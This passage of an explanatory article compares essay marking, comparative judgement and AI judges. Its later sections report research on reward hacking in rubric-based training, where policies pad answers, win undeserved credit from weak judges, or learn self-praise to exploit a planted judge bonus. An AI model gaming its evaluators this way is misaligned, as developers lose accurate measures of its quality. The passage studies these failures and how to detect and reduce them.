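| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Ranking in packs | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Ranking in packs | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

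Three examiners using levels-only marking took about as long as one examiner using ordinary marking, and their combined scores better predicted results on the other essay. Comparisons took about twice as long to predict those results equally well. With nearly 19 judgments per essay, comparisons predicted them slightly better than levels-only marking did, but took almost four times as long as ordinary marking.

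The differences in time are better established than the differences in accuracy. Walland and Benton used different essays for each method so that examiners wouldn't speed up by recognizing essays, but this made the accuracy figures harder to compare. The differences in predictive value among the three new methods weren't statistically significant. Ranking may also have had an unlucky sample, since the original marks on its essays were less predictive of marks on the other paper. The reported hours exclude training and supervision, and comparisons might reduce the need for both.

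The test could have favored marking, because examiners had marked the other essay in the ordinary way. In a follow-up, researchers scored that essay by comparison instead, and the predictive value of comparisons didn't change.

AQA had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it called comparisons impractical for marking exams on a large scale. It still found them useful for research, such as confirming that grade boundaries in two sets of GCSE English exams represented similar standards. That check needs far fewer scripts than marking does, and nobody has to explain an individual student's result.

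### More judgments or better judgments

When comparisons are more accurate than ordinary marking, it may be because more people have judged each essay. Benton and Gallacher tested this in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, using 150 GCSE essays. Seventeen examiners had each marked all the essays, and other examiners had compared them in randomly chosen pairs.

Benton and Gallacher replaced each real comparison with one reconstructed from marks. If the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, for example, they looked up the marks the first marker had given those essays. The essay with the higher mark won, and they chose at random if the marks were equal. They then turned the reconstructed results into scores with the usual statistical model. If seeing two essays together improves judgment, the real comparisons should have produced better scores than the reconstructed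 ones.

| Method | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with English Language coursework | Correlation with English Literature result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, adjusted for the markers | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, 13.4 per essay | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons reconstructed from marks | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
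| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The reconstructed comparisons did about as well as the real ones, so putting two essays side by side had no measurable benefit. The adjustment in the table corrects for differences in how severely markers mark and how widely they spread their marks. Two adjusted marks per essay matched the real comparisons and took about 60 percent as long. The marking times are estimated from a questionnaire, and the study covers only one type of essay.

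*Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalyzes published comparison studies using raw scores in place of a statistical model's estimates. Reliability and validity suffered in only about a fifth of cases, so comparisons often work without elaborate statistics. This doesn't address the point about the number of judgments, because the raw scores also combine many of them.

Benton and Gallacher's explanation doesn't fit the lawyers' results as easily. The win rates of 66.9 and 54.2 percent involve no pooling. Each lawyer also scored all three answers to a task, so a strict lawyer would have been strict with all of them. Something else must have favored comparisons in the lawyers' case.

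One possible explanation is length. In the school study, judges took about 3.5 minutes to compare two essays totaling roughly 1,000 words, enough time to read both, and their scores favored long essays no more than ordinary marks did. Another possible explanation is the form of the criteria. Examiners chose marks using broad descriptions of quality that they knew how to apply, while the lawyers awarded points for separate items on an unfamiliar list. Testing levels-only marking on the legal answers would help show whether the lawyers' problem was with criteria in general or with itemized rubrics.

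### Reliability figures that flatter comparisons

Supporters of comparative judgement often cite reliability figures above 0.9, which are higher than essay marking usually achieves. Researchers generally calculate these from a single round of judging, as the share of the variation in scores that isn't due to error:

reliability = (variance of scores − average squared error) / variance of scores

If the variance of the scores is 4 and the average squared error is 1, reliability is 0.75. Anything that spreads the scores out without increasing the estimated error raises reliability, even if the judges are no more consistent.

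Adaptive pairing, which matches essays with similar results so far, can make equally good essays appear to differ in quality. Suppose 16 essays are equally good and the judges choose by tossing a coin. After four rounds of pairing essays with the same record, one essay will have won every time and another will have lost every time. The model gives the lucky essay a high score because it has beaten other winners. From then on it mostly meets other lucky essays and wins about half the time, which is consistent with high scores for all of them. Random pairing would soon match it with unlucky essays, and its losses to them would lower its score.

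Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliability above 0.8 from random data. Results from real essays also cast doubt on the reliability figures for adaptive pairing. When examiners compared Benton and Gallacher's 150 essays adaptively, the reported reliability was 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs. Yet the adaptive scores predicted the students' other results slightly less well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.58, against 0.57 and 0.61 for random pairs.

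Richard Kimbell, who led early work on the adaptive method at Goldsmiths, University of London, recounts in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (2021) how Bramley's criticism led the software company to modify its algorithm. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), that company, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own. Chess-style tournaments can also make the bias much worse, according to the same work. Whitehouse and Pollitt's geography study used both tournament rounds and adaptive pairing, so its high reliability deserves caution too.

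Random pairing avoids this problem but needs more judgments. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends 41 comparisons per item, though it says the number depends partly on the conditions it simulated. Making 41 comparisons per essay for 1,000 essays would take about 1,250 hours at the speed of Walland and Benton's examiners, more than eight times as long as ordinary marking.

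### Agreement and accuracy

Even an accurate reliability figure shows only that judges would give similar scores again. If every judge preferred longer answers, they could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. In Walland and Benton's study, ranking in packs reached the highest reliability, 0.92, but its predictive value never rose above 0.64. Similarly, when several lawyers used the legal rubrics to score the same answer, their agreement was moderate, at 0.442, but the pooled scores barely reflected the intended order.

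Better agreement among people making comparisons is therefore only partial evidence that comparisons are more accurate. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people judged aesthetic quality both by comparing and by giving scores from 1 to 5. Each person's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's when they compared, and 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. Use of the scale also varied widely, with one person giving the top or bottom score 10 percent of the time and another 81 percent. A group's shared taste may be the best standard available for aesthetic quality, but a lawyer who disagrees with the group about legal advice may have noticed a mistake that the others missed.

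The same people can also give conflicting labels when the question changes. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons of answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. They converted the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. The converted ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons on 58 percent of pairs when people gave the labels and 59.4 percent when OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

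Those figures sound worse than they are because they count ties as disagreements. If someone rates both answers 6 but prefers one when comparing them, the two judgments hardly contradict each other. Judges also saw the answers in inconsistent pairs as closer in quality. In some cases, however, people seem to have valued different things when rating than when comparing. They rated the answer with more information higher but chose the more accurate one when they compared. Bansal and colleagues had no independent right answer to check against, so the disagreement doesn't show which label to trust.

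### What the labels are worth in training

In *When Is It Better to Compare Than to Score?* (2014), Nihar Shah and colleagues gave online workers a variety of tasks and found that comparisons were usually quicker and less noisy than scores. But a single comparison carries less information than a single score, so comparisons give better estimates only when their noise is low enough to make up for that.

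For AI judges, comparisons can cost more than ratings. Bansal and colleagues spent $150 on about 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 on about 46,500 comparisons. Five answers to a prompt need five ratings but form ten pairs, and the researchers ran each pair twice to cancel order effects, so comparing the same set of answers cost four times as much as rating them. People may save time by comparing because they can skim, but a developer pays for all the text that a model reads.

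Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on the AI ratings and another on the AI comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of several answers by Alpaca. When people compared these picks with a reference model's answers, the reward model trained on comparisons improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively. The advantage of training on comparisons therefore depended on the test, as did the choice between checklists and Skywork.

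*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Zhilin Wang and colleagues at Nvidia in 2024, compared the two kinds of label more directly. People had already rated a set of answers on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the researchers collected preference comparisons of the same answers. Reward models trained on either kind of label performed similarly, and the best model used both. The ratings used general scales, though, so the experiment didn't test detailed rubrics written for each prompt.

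Later training studies have tested such rubrics, but mostly against other ways of judging single answers. Rezaei and colleagues, for example, found that models trained with rewards based on human-written rubrics did better than models trained on an AI judge's scores on every test they used. Yang and colleagues didn't train any models on their lawyers' judgments, but they released both sets of labels. Other researchers can now train one reward model on the comparisons and another on the rubric scores, then test both on new legal tasks.

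## Grade inflation: scores that rise without better answers

A model can score higher after training without giving better answers, and universities have the same problem with grades. Plain A's made up roughly a quarter of undergraduate letter grades at Harvard twenty years ago and now make up nearly two-thirds, according to Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026). In *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (2026), the philosophy professor Susanna Rinard reports that their share in philosophy courses rose from 30 percent in 2015–16 to 66 percent ten years later, and warns that grades would become meaningless if the trend continued.

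The figures alone don't prove grade inflation, because students might be doing better work. But Harvard's handbook reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction", and two-thirds of a class can hardly be extraordinary compared with their classmates.

### Harvard's cap

In May 2026 Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to limit A's starting in fall 2027. A course may give A's to 20 percent of its undergraduates plus four more, according to the faculty's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, so a seminar of 10 can have six A's and a lecture course of 150 can have 34. There is no limit on A-minuses. Harvard will also award honors by average percentile rank instead of grade point average.

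The cap will hold down the share of A's, but that share won't show whether students' work has changed. In a course of 100 students, the professor can award up to 24 A's, whether next year's students all write better essays or all write worse ones. Percentile ranks have the same limitation. Inflation may also continue at the A-minus level, since many students who would have received an A will presumably get an A-minus.

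A cap can still help an employer who wants to know who did best in a course, but it treats every course as if its students were equally strong. *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, argues that "a common grading standard should not be confused with a common grading distribution". One of its examples is the university orchestra, whose members have all passed a demanding audition. Under the cap, most of them can't get an A even if they all play superbly.

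Rinard, who voted for the cap, describes the new A as "essentially comparative", while an A-minus still means full mastery, which everyone could in theory reach. Her course will use both kinds of grading. Written exams, marked against fixed expectations, will decide which students get a grade in the A range, and very hard multiple-choice exams will then decide which of those students get an A rather than an A-minus. Students can help each other prepare for the written exams without hurting their own results on them.

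Other teachers are responding with more detailed criteria. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (2026) reports that performance courses are replacing "vibes-based" grading with concrete metrics or considering dropping letter grades. The newspaper's editorial board doubts that punctuality, short written assignments or very detailed rubrics measure artistic merit. These measures may separate students well enough to satisfy the cap, but they will also give students a reason to work on whatever the teacher counts.

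### Three reasons a score can rise

Scores can rise because the answers are better, because the judges have become more lenient, or because the answers fit the measure more closely without being better. All three can happen at once, so the trend in scores is not enough to separate them.

Suppose a university's essays averaged 70 points ten years ago and average 82 now. Today's markers grade a mix of old and new essays without knowing which are which, and they give the old ones an average of 77. The old essays haven't changed, so seven points of the 12-point rise come from more lenient marking. (Exam boards in England also return to old scripts to keep standards steady.) The other five points could reflect better writing or better preparation for the rubric. To find out which, the university could set a task that students haven't prepared for, or ask expert readers who haven't seen the rubric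 to compare old essays with new ones.

| Cause of the rise | Old answers, scored again by today's judge | New answers against old ones, on a measure nobody prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Same score as before | Better |
| More lenient judge | Higher score than before | No better |
| Answers fitted to the measure | Same score as before | No better, or worse |

The new measure must not share the old one's biases. If its judges also prefer long answers, for example, padding will raise both scores without making the answers better.

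AI developers can run the leniency check with little effort by saving old answers and rescoring them. They need it mainly after changing the judge model's version, prompt or settings.

Developers can also track two judges' scores during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a cheap judge to supply the training reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. If the cheap judge simply scored every answer 10 points too high, its curve would stay 10 points above the stronger judge's.

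On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions, the stronger judge's score rose to 31 percent by about step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. A fixed bias in either judge can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. The stronger judge could still have made more mistakes as the answers changed, so the researchers also examined which criteria the cheap judge wrongly credited and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

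### ChatGPT as a marker

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. They prompted each version in four ways. The academics who originally marked the essays gave an average of 66.1 out of 100. Seven of ChatGPT's eight averages were higher, by up to 7.3 points, and the other was 3.6 points lower.

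The biggest increases came when a model had only the rubric and marked all the essays in a single chat. GPT-4o's marks were 7.1 points above the academics' and GPT-5.1's were 7.3 above. When the essays weren't all marked in one chat, GPT-4o's marks were only 1.2 points above the academics', which could be chance, and GPT-5.1's were 3.6 below. The essays and the rubric were the same, so better writing can't explain the increase. Kay and colleagues speculate that the models' marking drifted upward during the chat, but they didn't check whether later essays got higher marks than earlier ones. A developer can avoid the risk by starting a new chat for every judgment.

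ChatGPT didn't mark every essay higher than a person did, though. The researchers' statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked at 80. Part of this narrowing is a statistical effect. Only one academic marked each essay, and the researchers chose essays with a wide range of marks, so some of the extreme marks were probably due to luck. A second person's marks would also have been closer to the middle, but probably not so close that the two essays ended up one point apart.

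A judge like this inflates the scores of poor answers and also makes progress hard to see. If a system's answers improved from a 50 to an 80 by human ratings, the judge's score would hardly change.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are no longer leading models, but the Cambridge-led study of AI marking tested models that were current in April 2026, and their marks also bunched toward the middle (University of Cambridge, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, 2026). The AI markers also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with complex sentences. A student who knew this could raise a mark without improving the argument, and a policy in training can learn to do the same by trial and error.

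### Training with a weak judge

Reward hacking happens when a policy learns to raise its reward without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The judge can give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it can correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

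They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades didn't affect training. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with this panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

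Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the previous check and calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly awarded 100 points and all three members rejected criteria worth 39 of them, the rate was 39 percent.

| Share of new credit that the whole panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
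|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, start of training | 39% | 63% |
| Weak judge, end of training | 65% | 75% |
| Strong judge, throughout | 15–21% | 19–28% |

These estimates are cautious because one panel member's approval was enough to keep a criterion out of the count. The problem also appeared in larger policies. In medicine with the weak judge, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

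The weak judge's total score kept climbing after the panel's had stopped, so undeserved credit was accumulating. The rising share of bad credit therefore can't be explained only by the policy running out of real improvements to make. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores peaked at about the same time as the panel's. A developer who stopped training halfway would have kept nearly all of the benefit.

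The judge was no more lenient at the end of training than at the beginning, so the increase came from the answers, which had changed to fit the judge's existing weaknesses. In 36 percent of the wrong rulings, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, for example by crediting "cool the burn for twenty minutes" to an answer that only says to cool it. In another 35 percent, it credited something the answer at most implied, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

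Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. At intervals during training, they had the policy write answers while it could see the rubrics, then calculated how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing them. If training works, that likelihood should rise. With the weak judge, it stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer who can't afford a panel could use this measure to decide when to stop.

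### Training with an incomplete rubric

A better judge solved only part of the problem. After the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they judged without them.

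Their ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters instead of 2,100. They also covered more, which is mostly what the rubrics rewarded. Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6 percent was on criteria for avoiding something, such as a false or invented claim. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent,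 while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

The imbalance is understandable because a rubric author who knows how to treat a burn can quickly list what a good answer should mention, but can't list every wrong thing an answer might say. An answer that gets all three items of the burn rubric right scores 12 out of 12 even if it also recommends toothpaste, which is bad for burns.

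Under such a rubric, a policy that can't predict what the judge will reward scores best by adding more. If an extra paragraph has a 30 percent chance of earning 3 points and can't lose any, it adds 0.9 points on average, even if most such paragraphs are irrelevant or some are wrong. Consistent with this, among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, although the proportion of false claims hardly changed. But the researchers didn't train with a rebalanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

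The 78.4 percent figure also depends on what the panel was asked to value. The judges without rubrics still had a prompt that listed the five specific qualities in the table, with instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Many patients would agree with that last instruction, but it penalizes the habit that the training encouraged. Both groups of judges therefore had criteria, and they reached opposite conclusions because the criteria differed.

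The problem seems milder on HealthBench, where inclusion criteria carry 76 percent of the weight in the physician-written rubrics. Without rubrics, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 57 percent of prompts, excluding those where either kind of judging produced a tie. But the trained model's score on the physicians' criteria rose from 21 to about 32 percent, so the training probably taught it some useful medicine along with the padding. Each setup had only one training run, and models rather than doctors did the final judging.

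### Leaving out criteria at random

One remedy is to add more penalties to the rubrics, but someone has to think of them. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried a method called Rubric Dropout, which leaves the rubrics unchanged but ignores part of them at each training step. For example, a rubric with ten criteria might count only five of them at one step and a different five the next time the prompt comes up. All the answers to a prompt at a given step are scored on the same five criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Tests still use the whole rubric.

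Scoring each answer on only some of the criteria is meant to make shortcuts unreliable. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary may satisfy "well organized" on thousands of prompts. If that criterion counts only half the time, the habit is rewarded only half the time. An answer that is good in many ways will still do well whichever criteria are used.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, ignoring about half of the criteria had these effects on the stronger judge's scores:

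| Stronger judge's score | Health, full rubric | Health, dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest point in training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. A developer who can afford regular checks by a strong judge could get much of the benefit by stopping near the peak. Dropout is more useful to developers who can't afford those checks, because it adds no judging costs.

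Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward clear organization and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25 percent of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together, so that both would be dropped half the time. This improved the results further.

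Neither version can add a penalty that the rubric lacks, so the burn answer loses no points for the toothpaste under the whole rubric or any part of it. The stronger judge in this study also graded with rubrics, so its scores may have missed the same kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues' panel noticed.

### Confident wording and comparisons

Rubrics can reward padding, but judges who compare two answers can also be swayed by qualities that have nothing to do with the question. Length helped answers win with the lawyers in JudgmentBench, for example. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges are more easily swayed when they compare answers or when they score them one at a time.

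They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chat models, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts the same and leave any errors in place. If the rewritten answer now won, the judgment had flipped. Averaged over four judges, the results were:

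| Change to the losing answer | Comparisons that flipped | Absolute scores that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The absolute scores were overall ratings from 1 to 7, not totals from itemized rubrics. Some of their apparent stability may come from the coarse scale. Suppose a judge would rate two answers 5.1 and 4.9 on a finer scale, and rewriting the weaker one in a confident tone raises its rating by 0.3. If the judge reports whole numbers, both answers get a 5 before and after the rewrite, so the scores don't show the bias. A judge with the same 0.3-point bias who compares the answers directly would switch from the first to the second.

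In a separate test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. Under absolute scoring, the judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases. When comparing the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent, although the prompt offered that option. If a judge doesn't declare a tie between equally good answers, it can only choose between them by style.

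Coarse scores don't explain everything. In another test, one answer followed all three instructions and the other broke one or more. The two largest judges usually recognized the better answer with either method. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when that answer had broken only one or two instructions, but barely changed the accuracy of absolute scores. The scale was therefore fine enough to register a broken instruction, and judges using it still resisted the confident tone.

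This is good evidence that separate scoring helps when the requirements are clear and checkable. It doesn't show how much style affects separate scores for an essay or advice, where the judge has no simple rule to apply. The MT-Bench conversations are closer to that case, but the researchers counted ties only in the formatting test, so we don't know how much of the gap between 35 and 9 percent comes from coarse scores.

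The judges were also versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which were well behind the leading models by 2026. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel provides some indirect evidence about newer judges. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 saw both answers together and mostly rejected the much longer one. Both studies told their judges to ignore length, but elaborate wording still swayed Tripathi and colleagues' judges. The newer models may follow such instructions better, or the false claims in the long answers may have made the choice easy. Rerunning the MT-Bench test with newer judges, and with a scale from 0 to 100 to reduce ties, would give stronger evidence.

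Style can also change how models rank. Tripathi and colleagues made answers from the three lowest-ranked chat models more assertive and ranked all the models again. The three climbed considerably in the ranking based on comparisons, while the ranking based on absolute scores changed less.

### Reward models that training pushed too far

Researchers have documented score inflation in training for longer with comparisons than with rubrics. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting new human judgments throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimized answers to score highly on those smaller models.

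The large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. A reward model that learns from comparisons can predict preferences well for the kinds of answers in its training data, but a policy in training moves toward unusual answers that happen to score high. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with rubrics. In both cases, the policy trained against a fixed, imperfect measure for long enough to exploit its weaknesses.

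Comparisons can also miss inflation that began with a rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a judge so that they would know which gains were undeserved. They added 0.5 to an answer's rubric score whenever it had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. It found a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers.

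One policy, trained with a bonus on instruction-following prompts, learned to praise its own answers. It scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge favored its style. A policy trained with the same bonus on health prompts did worse on both a health test and Arena-Hard, so comparisons revealed the problem in only one of the two cases.

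### Which pressure inflates which format

A lenient judge raises scores against criteria but not win rates, provided the judge is equally lenient to both answers. The judge's standard then cancels out, as Pollitt argued about exam markers. Win rates among a group of current systems can't all rise, because one system's win is another's loss. If every developer makes its answers more flattering, the average win rate stays at 50 percent and, as with Harvard's cap, doesn't show that the answers have got worse.

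Inflation becomes visible when new systems are compared with a fixed, older one. If judges favor flattery, win rates against the older system can rise with each new system even if the answers are no better in substance. Training on comparisons has a similar effect, because the reward model still reflects the judges' earlier preferences while the policy adapts to them.

| Pressure | Scores against criteria | Comparisons |
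|---|---|---|
| The judge becomes more lenient | Rise | Stay the same if both answers benefit equally |
| Training rewards a list of things to include | Rise as answers grow longer | Can expose the padding if the judge checks facts |
| Answers become more assertive or flattering | Change little when requirements are clear | Favor the restyled answers |
| Training continues too long on a fixed measure | Rise after quality has peaked | Reward-model scores rise after quality has peaked |

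A developer who trains on rubrics should therefore have judges compare new answers with old ones without seeing the rubric, and tell them to check the facts. A developer who trains on comparisons gains more from checking answers against criteria that style can't satisfy, such as whether the stated dose is correct. Either check loses its value once the developer uses it as a training reward, because the policy will adapt to it too.

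## Ceiling effects: what happens when most answers pass

Scores can also stay flat while quality keeps rising, because most answers already have full marks. This loss of information is called a ceiling effect. A tester who sees ten systems all score 98 percent learns little about which is best. The loss can matter more in training, because a common way of learning from rubric scores uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt.

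### Rubric scores graded on a curve

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, often eight, and a judge scores each of them. The algorithm then gives every answer an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average score divided by the group's spread. If r is an answer's score, m is the average and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores, then:

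advantage = (r − m) / s

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Developers add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose seven answers score 0.9 and one scores 1.0. The average is 0.9125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The best answer is 0.0875 above the average, so its advantage is 0.0875/0.033, or about 2.65. Each of the others is 0.0125 below the average and gets about −0.38. Other groups of eight give these results:

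| Scores | Average | Spread | Advantage of the best | Advantage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.9, one at 1.0 | 0.9125 | 0.033 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Seven at 0.1, one at 0.2 | 0.1125 | 0.033 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Seven at 0.90, one at 0.91 | 0.9013 | 0.0033 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Eight at 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In GRPO, a nearly perfect group of eight answers and a nearly worthless one can produce the same advantages, so training can discourage an answer that scores 0.9 in the first group and encourage one that scores 0.2 in the second. The criteria still determine which answer is ahead, but the credit an answer gets depends on the other seven, as when a teacher grades an exam on a curve. GRPO therefore turns criterion judgments into norm-referenced scores. If all eight answers are perfect, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

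The formula also doesn't account for the size of the gap, which makes judging errors harmful near the ceiling. If all eight answers deserve 1.0 and the judge wrongly fails one on a single criterion, that answer gets −2.65. The error counts as much as a real difference, and real differences become rarer as the answers improve.

Once every answer meets the important criteria, minor ones can determine the update in the same way, whatever their weight. If all eight answers about the burn get the water and the butter right and only one explains when to see a doctor, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. The advantage would be the same if the doctor item were worth half a point instead of 3. Leaving out the division by s preserves the size of the gap, but eight identical scores still provide no training signal.

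### How often all the scores match

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often this happens. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for them, alternating between the two on a fixed schedule. A smaller model judged the answers. At five points in training, they tested the same 100 prompts and counted the groups in which every answer had exactly the same score.

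| Training step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with identical scores | 32% | 27% | 27% | 29% | 44% |

The share stayed near 30 percent for most of the run and rose only at the last checkpoint, so this is only modest evidence that the problem gets worse with training. It is better evidence that the problem is large throughout, since at least a quarter of the prompts gave the policy nothing to learn from at every checkpoint. The problem persisted even though the model kept learning to write better rubrics. The model's average on five tests rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000, though the tied groups may not be the reason.

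Identical scores don't always indicate a ceiling, because the answers might all have failed or might be near copies of each other. In a separate run with their own training method, RACE, Chen, Jiang and colleagues found identical scores in 24.5 percent of 32,653 groups of answers. Every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5 percent of the tied groups, and 0.2 or less in 2.2 percent.

### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

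Replacing the whole rubric with a harder one would also discard criteria that still separate good answers from bad ones. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks each criterion separately and calls it saturated when all eight answers get full marks on it. A second model then reads the answers, looks for differences in quality that the rest of the rubric misses, and replaces up to three saturated criteria. Before the policy learns from the answers, the judge scores them on the new criteria. Criteria that every answer fails stay in place, because they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

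In one test of the method, all eight video scripts contained every element the user had asked for, so the criterion for covering those elements no longer distinguished them. The replacement criterion was whether the plot explained its events. One script scored zero because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained. Another kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues.

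Tian, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and had GPT-5.4 score its scripts on twelve fixed measures that weren't part of the training reward. The results, averaged over four training runs and three kinds of video, were:

| Training reward | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Saturated criteria replaced with desired qualities | 74.0 |
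| Saturated criteria replaced with a mixture | 74.6 |
| Saturated criteria replaced with flaws to avoid | 75.8 |

Criteria about flaws did best, which fits the earlier finding that rubrics reward answers far more for what they include than for what they avoid. A rubric writer can't foresee that an answer will recommend toothpaste for a burn, but someone who reads the policy's current answers can see it and add a penalty.

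People also preferred the scripts from the best version. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model wrote them, with three students judging each pair. The majority chose the model with changing criteria in 38 pairs and the model with a fixed rubric in 13. The gains were small on two broader writing tests, with scores of 8.34 against 8.26 on a scale from 1 to 10 and 4.26 against 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 5.

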